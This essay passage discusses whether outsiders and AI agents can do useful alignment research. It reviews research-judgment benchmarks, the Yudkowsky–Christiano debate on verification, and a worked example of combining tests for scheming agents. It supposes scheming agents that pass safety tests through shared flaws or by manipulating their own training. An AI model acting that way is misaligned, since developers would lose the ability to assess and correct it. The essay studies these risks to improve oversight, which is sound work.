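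The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers who had taken no part in the labeller's discussion. None of the other models did reliably better than chance, including Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents that had reduced all ten measurable failures. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Because there were so few pairs, each model's figure could be off by about ten percentage points.

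The 77% figure overstates how much experts usually agree. Before the discussions, and counting all judgments regardless of confidence, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals for the same question only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when only strongly confident judgments were counted, and requiring the two-point gap raised it further. For an ordinary pair of proposals, one expert's preference is therefore almost no help in predicting another's. The diabetes judges' agreement was modest, but better than this.

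Readers of *TASTE* raised this and other objections when it appeared online. One noted that the people could discuss and revise their judgments while the models could not. One of the researchers conceded in reply that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which is hardly enough for a considered opinion.

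Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which discussion can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave, and 21% came from different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. More careful reading would not settle these last two kinds of disagreement.

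A label therefore records which proposal one confident researcher preferred, and the human figure measures how often colleagues agreed. Neither shows which experiment the field would have learned more from. All ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they may share assumptions. If one of those assumptions is false, a model would lose marks for correctly rejecting it.

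Some of the models' errors do look like bad judgment, though. The models focused on how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the instructions asked them not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals were written for the same question. On the 74 pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. Part of the gap between models and people may therefore come from a fixable error.

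### Judgment scored by results

When researchers can run experiments, the results can be a better standard than opinion. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test only described experiments and interpreted their results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code, which kept programming skill out of the measurement. Each run had 40 hours on one graphics processor.

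Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and measured how much computing a model needed to match the best human score on each task. If the expert took 20 hours and the model took 10, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multipliers have doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring the computing used, have improved much more slowly, and that improvement has not sped up.

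So models do have some research judgment, and can choose experiments better than strong specialists when each choice produces a result within hours. The TasteVal results make the gap between models and people in research judgment look smaller, but make the gap between models' performance on checkable work and on work without a test look larger. Jaffe and Sherburn say they deliberately made the tasks easy to verify, with quick feedback. They also fixed the research problem in advance, so TasteVal does not measure whether a model can tell which problems are worth working on.

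### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite a test in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes what seems to be the same study. Agents got the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on them. They completed the engineering without help but made no real progress on the questions, and the original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents misjudged the standard for publication, were bad at abandoning failing approaches, and responded unimaginatively to flaws in their designs.

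Two papers are a small sample, and reviewers who have already answered a question themselves may judge a different answer harshly. A single test also cannot show that the gap is growing. Better evidence of growth is that TasteVal multipliers rose quickly while successive models stayed near chance on TASTE, although 92 pairs are too few to detect modest progress.

Evidence from outside AI safety is more mixed. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models design better political economy studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Designing a study is hardly a crisp task, so the result suggests that models can do well even where software can't mark the answer. The models seem weaker at choosing what to study, though a leading scientist's published questions are a high bar.

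In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a weakness at a later stage. They had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature up to 2025, and compared these with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models often reached the same problems as people but rarely the same concrete approaches. Matching the field's choices doesn't show that a proposal is right, any more than matching an expert's preference does, so they also had experts review the work without knowing its source. The models' proposals trailed the human papers most on expected success, and those whose ideas no human paper shared did worst. This is some evidence that the judges of the diabetes proposals were right to mark down the most novel ones. However, several of the six models were small and inexpensive, and stronger models might do better.

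*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) recommends delegating tasks with an easily verified numerical score even to untrusted AI systems, and gives contests like ARC's as an example. People would still have to choose which scores are worth improving. That choice is a fuzzy task, and a mistake in it could produce the undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, even if every score is accurate.

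### From agents to people

The agents' success on crisp tasks is probably evidence about human outsiders too, because the likely explanation does not depend on the solver being an AI. An automatic score lets a solver discard bad ideas without knowing the field's opinion of them. The 28 researchers had published on the subject but worked without that feedback, and on three of the seven failures they produced nothing that both passed the checks and scored above zero. An outsider who could try a method, see the score and try again might well overtake them. The study does not test this, since the agents differed from the people in speed and number of attempts as well as in feedback.

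AI agents' failure on fuzzy tasks is weaker evidence about outsiders. Tasks with automatic scores are easier to build, and one of TASTE's authors expects developers to keep improving models on them, so the gap between models' performance on the two kinds of task may partly reflect their training. Outsiders such as geologists or retired dentists have had no such training, and may have learned to judge research in fields where mistakes eventually came to light. However, outsiders may not know about relevant earlier work, a disadvantage the models mostly lack. In 9% of the disagreements over TASTE, one researcher did not know about such work, and this would presumably happen more often with people from distant fields.

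Giving TASTE to physicists or economists would cost little, but their scores would be hard to interpret because the labels are insiders' preferences. An outsider who matched 55% of them might have poor judgment or might have noticed something the insiders had missed. A funder could learn more by running both experiments in some of the pairs, which are modelled on four-month projects for one or two people, and comparing the results with the choices made by the models, insiders and outsiders. Judges would still have to decide which experiment had taught more, but they would have results to base that decision on.

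## Arguments about whether success elsewhere carries over to alignment

No one has yet compared outsiders with insiders on fuzzy alignment tasks, so people who disagree about what outsiders can contribute have to argue from general considerations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a prominent sceptic. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he writes that a funder cannot pay $5 million each to "legible geniuses from other fields" and expect great alignment work.

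By legible, Yudkowsky means that other people can easily see the talent, because in some fields it soon becomes clear which results are good. He gives three reasons why a reputation earned there may not carry over:

1. These people might not do equally great work without quick feedback.
2. They chose fields where their talent would show, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere.
3. They probably lack the ability that alignment needs, simply because it is rare.

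He adds that neither these people nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad without his help. But he concedes that very talented people who are interested in alignment and have read up on it have better prospects than someone chosen at random.

Yudkowsky mainly objects to paying people in advance based on their reputation. He has more hope, though not much, for a credible promise to pay large sums afterwards to anyone who produces good work, which is similar to a posted contest.

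### What a record in another field is worth

Psychology gives some support to the worry about feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, write that people become experts through experience only if they get immediate, accurate feedback, which requires a predictable task. A chemist learns which reactions to try by watching reactions succeed and fail, and that skill may be no help with a question about scheming. But alignment researchers have had no better feedback on that question.

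A direct test would use questions that were fuzzy when researchers faced them but have since been answered. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI agents on completed research projects that the agents have not seen. A funder could do this with people by showing outsiders and insiders the records of an unpublished alignment project up to some decision and asking them to predict the next experiment's result. If eminent chemists did no better than ordinary ones, Yudkowsky would be right that their eminence means little in alignment. The persuasion tournament slightly supports his view, since superforecasters underestimated near-term AI progress by more than the specialists did. But the tournament's questions were answered within a few years, so they don't test work without feedback.

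If talented people chose their fields because talent is easy to see there, they should drift towards the easily scored parts of alignment once they arrive, and a funder could check what they work on. Only a few cases are on record. Alexander Turner, who came to the AI Alignment Prize from molecular design, went on to study whether AI agents seek power, which is not easy to score. But he chose to enter, and may not resemble someone who comes for $5 million.

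Yudkowsky makes much the same complaint about insiders. He thinks almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. John Wentworth, a judge of the AI Alignment Awards, makes a similar complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), using the story of a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is there. If they are right, the complaint is no reason to prefer insiders.

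Yudkowsky describes the rare ability as noticing deadly difficulties before anyone else has argued for them, and he says he doesn't know how to teach it. If it is rare, a funder who hires a handful of famous people will probably miss it, and a wide search looks better. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has it, whatever their field. An alignment field of 300 people then has a 3% chance of including anyone who does, while a pool of 100,000 almost certainly includes several. Even if alignment researchers were ten times as likely as other people to have it, the chance for the 300 would be only 26%.

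Those numbers are invented. A real estimate would need a count of how often newcomers raise a serious difficulty that specialists accept as new. ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge comes closest to such a count, because several entries contained ideas new to ARC. This suggests that the ability to contribute something is not extremely rare among volunteers, though Yudkowsky has a higher standard in mind.

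A wide search also needs someone who can recognise good work among the results. Yudkowsky says the field could not tell real progress from noise, and that another billion dollars would buy mostly noise. Paying for work after it is done doesn't solve this, because judges can wait for more evidence but still have to decide which work was good. The AI Alignment Prize worked this way on a much smaller scale, and its judges still had to rely on their own opinions.

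### Replies from Christiano and Karnofsky

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, responded to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He doesn't discuss the passage about geniuses, but he disputes several of the beliefs behind it.

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky conflates the claim that developers must get alignment right on the first attempt that matters with the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, unmet standards for understanding a network's internal workings, and unanswered theoretical questions. People used to quick feedback could get some from problems like these.

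He also thinks that Yudkowsky judges how hard alignment is largely from his own experience working on it. Very few people had worked on alignment by 2022, and Christiano doubts that MIRI could make significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI agent that accepts correction is therefore weak evidence that others would fail. This is the point in the reply that most favours outsiders, because it implies that the field has not yet tried hard enough to know which skills it needs.

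Yudkowsky had offered his list as a test, saying that a core alignment researcher would have to be able to write it from scratch without prompting. Christiano answers that the list mostly collects points people had made before. He says that ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity, and that Yudkowsky's list leaves out about half of them. The test also seems too demanding, since many physicists who could not have invented quantum mechanics did useful work with it once others had.

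Christiano doesn't claim that all of alignment offers feedback. He agrees that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He also thinks people will have to rely on careful reasoning to an unusual degree for some of the highest-level questions. His reply therefore supports the case for outsiders on the parts of alignment where researchers can run experiments or prove theorems, but leaves open how well they would do on the highest-level questions.

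Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, had made a different case for newcomers earlier in 2022, when he urged people to enter ARC's contest. He argued that the field was so young that entrants had little past research to read and probably needed only some familiarity with machine learning. The task was also manageable, he said, because entrants had to make only one proposal in a back-and-forth whose earlier steps ARC had published. Karnofsky had asked ARC naive questions himself, including why some very simple training methods would not work. ARC had assumed readers would see the reason, and it rewrote the passage.

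This is a good argument for letting newcomers in, but it doesn't show that they will do well. Karnofsky warned that most people would find the contest difficult and confusing, and that alignment theory had no natural feedback, so a researcher could easily spend years on what he called fake progress. The results supported both sides of his case, since many newcomers managed to enter but most explored approaches that ARC had already considered. His argument has also weakened with time, because there is now far more alignment work that a newcomer might unknowingly repeat.

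### Whether checking is easier than producing

A contest makes sense only if the seeker can check a solution with less skill and effort than it would take to find one. Christiano thinks this is true of nearly all research, and writes that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, takes a similar view in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are not good at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if an AI model points to a possible bug, a person can decide whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it. With such help, people might be able to check work they could not check alone.

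Wentworth disagrees in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He says that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find it was worse than it should be in ways he hadn't noticed when he bought it. One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows hot air out of the house and so draws warm air in through gaps elsewhere. The buyer standing in front of it feels only the cold air. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects the same problem when people hand over alignment research, because they don't know what to pay attention to.

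Several readers replied that Christiano claims checking is easier than producing, not that checking is easy. For example, someone who misses a refrigerator's faults is still better off buying one than building one. Wentworth answered that AI is different because a single property that people cannot check, such as strategic deception, can block the whole arrangement if their survival depends on it.

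Both points can be right, because they apply to different decisions. Suppose one submission in a hundred is sound, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. This reviewer is much better at recognising good work than most people are at producing it. But only about 8% of the accepted submissions are sound, because unsound submissions are so much more common. For 90% of the accepted submissions to be sound, the reviewer would have to accept only about one unsound submission in a thousand. A seeker who can safely test each accepted idea doesn't need that accuracy, but a developer who is relying on one to deploy a dangerous system does.

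Another of Wentworth's readers noted that people who write their own code can keep to methods they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever the author used. This is a particular problem with written arguments from outsiders, because their advantage is supposed to be an unfamiliar method, which the reviewer may have to learn before judging the argument.

In a 2022 online exchange with Christiano and Leike, Wentworth argued that only a tiny fraction of the proposals that would convince a reviewer are actually good, because being good is an extra requirement on top of looking good. Christiano replied that this would apply equally to proposals by people, and he thought it only partly true of those. Wentworth answered that people writing their own proposals can see how they arrived at them, so they don't have to judge by the result alone. A seeker reading an outsider's proposal lacks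 that advantage, though an outsider can partly make up for this by describing the failed attempts and the reasons for each step.

Christiano placed alignment between mathematics, where people can easily check work, and fields that depend on complicated judgments. He thought some kinds of alignment work were much easier to check than others.

More recent statements suggest a narrower disagreement. In late 2025 an Anthropic researcher wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned, but that alignment was still unsolved. Leike was more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Anthropic's models improved greatly in automated audits during 2025, but Leike also wrote that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for a good part of the year.

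Leike doesn't think this has to hold up research by AI agents, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment and could probably write scoring rules for others. He adds that deciding what is worth trying takes up only a small fraction of his team's time. One reader objected that research requires judgment throughout, including in how to structure a program, what to plot and which patterns to report, so nobody can isolate that judgment and check it separately.

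The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of alignment depends on work that people cannot yet check well. The answer matters to outsiders because whenever researchers find a sound way to measure progress in an area, they can post its problems and judge entries without having to assess the people who submitted them.

### Poor feedback weakens insiders too

If poor feedback is a reason to doubt a brilliant chemist's views on alignment, it may also be a reason to doubt those of people who have worked on alignment for years. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that whether a professional's intuition deserves trust depends on whether the environment is predictable and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. Weather forecasters meet both conditions, because similar atmospheric patterns tend to produce similar weather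 and forecasters soon find out whether they were right.

Nobody has met these conditions for judging whether a highly capable AI agent is scheming, because researchers have not seen a series of such agents, guessed which ones were scheming and then found out whether they were right. Christiano uses a similar argument against Yudkowsky's intuitions about AI. He writes that if 20 years of work had given Yudkowsky good evidence for them, Yudkowsky should be able to predict better than other people. Christiano sees no such record, and mentions that Yudkowsky, an outsider to physics, wrongly predicted that physicists would be mistaken about the existence of the Higgs boson.

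This argument gives readers a reason to trust insiders less, but no reason to trust outsiders more, because outsiders have had no more practice at spotting schemers. Suppose a reader would normally let an insider's opinion multiply the odds of a claim by 4, and an outsider's by 1.5. After learning that insiders have had no useful feedback on this kind of claim, the reader lowers the insider's figure to 1.5 but has no reason to raise the outsider's.

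The change does help an outsider who disagrees with an insider. A reader who starts at even odds would previously have moved to about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the insider's view, but now stays at even odds. That is a reason to listen to the outsider's argument, though not to accept its conclusion. The change also matters to funders comparing applicants, because an insider's years in the field should count for less.

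How much less depends on the task, since Kahneman and Klein's conditions can hold for one part of a job and not another. An alignment researcher finds out within hours whether a training run worked, and so may have good intuitions about which experiments will run smoothly. Insiders also know things that don't depend on intuition, such as which proposals have already failed. That knowledge would have helped the entrants who sent ARC versions of the same proposal about a second AI.

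Outsiders would have an absolute advantage if training in the field taught people a shared mistake, as nineteenth-century physicists learned to believe in the aether. Poor feedback in alignment is not enough to show that the field has such a mistake. The conditions also concern intuition, and nobody has to decide whose intuition to trust if outsiders send an argument that others can check step by step, as Maximilian Snyder did with his proof about shutdown.

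### Whether the solved parts add up

Even if outsiders do well on the checkable parts, a developer still has to decide whether a particular system is safe, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that this decision involves the hardest judgments. The developer needs what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming. The evidence would have to come from proxies, and someone has to judge what each proxy implies about the agent and then combine them. They are mainly concerned with research by AI agents, but they say that research by people has the same weaknesses.

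A simple example shows how much depends on combining the solutions. Suppose five outsiders each solve a posted subproblem, and each solution provides a test for scheming. A safe agent passes each test 80% of the time and a scheming one 20% of the time, so a pass is four times as likely if the agent is safe. The developer starts from even odds, and the agent passes all five tests.

If the tests are independent, the developer can multiply the five 4 to 1 ratios to get 1,024 to 1. If they are completely dependent, all five must give the same result, so the combined ratio is still 4 to 1.

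Real tests probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all five tests share a flaw that lets a scheming agent pass each one as often as a safe agent does, and that the tests are otherwise independent. If a scheming agent passes each test about 13% of the time when the flaw is absent, passing a single test can still favour safety by 4 to 1. But a scheming agent would almost never pass all five without the flaw, so nearly all of its chance of passing them comes from the 10% of cases where the flaw exists. A safe agent is therefore about ten times as likely to pass all five.

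| Relationship between the five tests | Odds of safety | Probability of safety | Chance that the agent is scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,025 |
| 10% chance of a shared flaw | 10 to 1 | 91% | 1 in 11 |
| Completely dependent | 4 to 1 | 80% | 1 in 5 |

More tests of the same kind would hardly change the middle row. However many the agent passes, the odds cannot exceed 10 to 1, because repeating tests that share the flaw cannot rule it out. Even if all five solutions were correct by their own criteria, a developer who assumed the tests were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost 100.

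Developers may also find it hard to tell which row they are in. Bowkis and colleagues note that pieces of evidence can share errors because the same AI agents produced them, the same reviewers approved them, or they rest on the same methods. A group of papers can be dependent as a whole even when every pair of them is independent. The relationship can also change suddenly, for instance if a new agent learns to manipulate its own training and so defeats every test that assumed it could not.

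A developer who misjudged how well success elsewhere carries over to alignment might discover the mistake only after deploying the agent. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of agents helps assess the next, so an agent that passed by mistake could help assess its successor.

Outsiders might help with this problem in a way that has little to do with solving harder problems. In the middle row, another test with the same possible flaw leaves the odds at about 10 to 1. A sixth test that favours safety by 4 to 1 and cannot share the flaw raises them to 40 to 1, or 98%. Someone from another field may be more likely to supply such a test. The reader who objected to Leike's optimism similarly argued that human science corrects itself because different groups work independently and make different mistakes, and that a field relying on a few closely related AI models would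 lose this protection.

But solvers in a contest try to meet the seeker's criterion. If ARC or Anthropic writes all five problem statements with the same assumption about how agents behave, five solvers from five different fields will produce tests that share it. To get independent evidence, the seeker may have to let outsiders help define the problems.

### Choosing the parts

Supporters of contests can reply that researchers nearly always make progress on hard problems by solving checkable parts, usually without knowing beforehand how the parts will fit together. The Busy Beaver group settled its machines a few at a time. Christiano expects much of alignment to resemble ordinary research and development, and Leike points to several areas where people have found a way to score progress. Bowkis and colleagues themselves think that dividing up a fuzzy task is useful whenever the pieces are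 easier to judge than the whole, even if some pieces remain fuzzy. They consider it an open question how far this holds for alignment.

Researchers in other fields often choose problems because they look soluble, so their record of success makes dividing problems up look more reliable than it is. Christiano concedes that alignment is different, because people took it up for its importance and nobody has made sure that it is tractable. Nickerson and Zenger's work on firms also counts against the comparison, since they found markets a poor way to solve problems whose parts are closely entangled.

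A seeker can also post the wrong part of a larger problem. ARC's two questions about filling in tables were precise and checkable, but ARC soon expected to drop the requirement that had prompted them. Wentworth would presumably say that researchers are drawn to measurable problems because they are easier to work on, even if the problems that matter are elsewhere.

Outsiders might also help define problems. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that successful solvers from other fields may have seen the problem differently from the firm that posted it. They conclude that firms should let solvers redefine problems, and that seeking outside views while designing a problem might make it easier to solve. Their data can't be used to test this, because the firms had settled the problem statements before any solver saw them. The Harvard diabetes contest asked outsiders for questions, and specialists found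 some of them worth funding, but nobody has compared the results with what questions chosen by specialists would have produced.

Elliott Thornley's work on shutdown is the best example from alignment, because Thornley is a philosopher and other researchers adopted his way of dividing the problem. David Thorstad objects that it leaves out the most important case, in which someone has already asked the agent to stop.

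Their dispute is about whether Thornley divided the problem in the right place, and no solution criterion can settle that. Bowkis and colleagues class choosing research directions as a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. An outsider who proposes a new way to divide up alignment may contribute something more valuable than a solution to a posted problem, but reviewers will have to judge the proposal without the kind of test that let the crystallographer and the retired chemist win.
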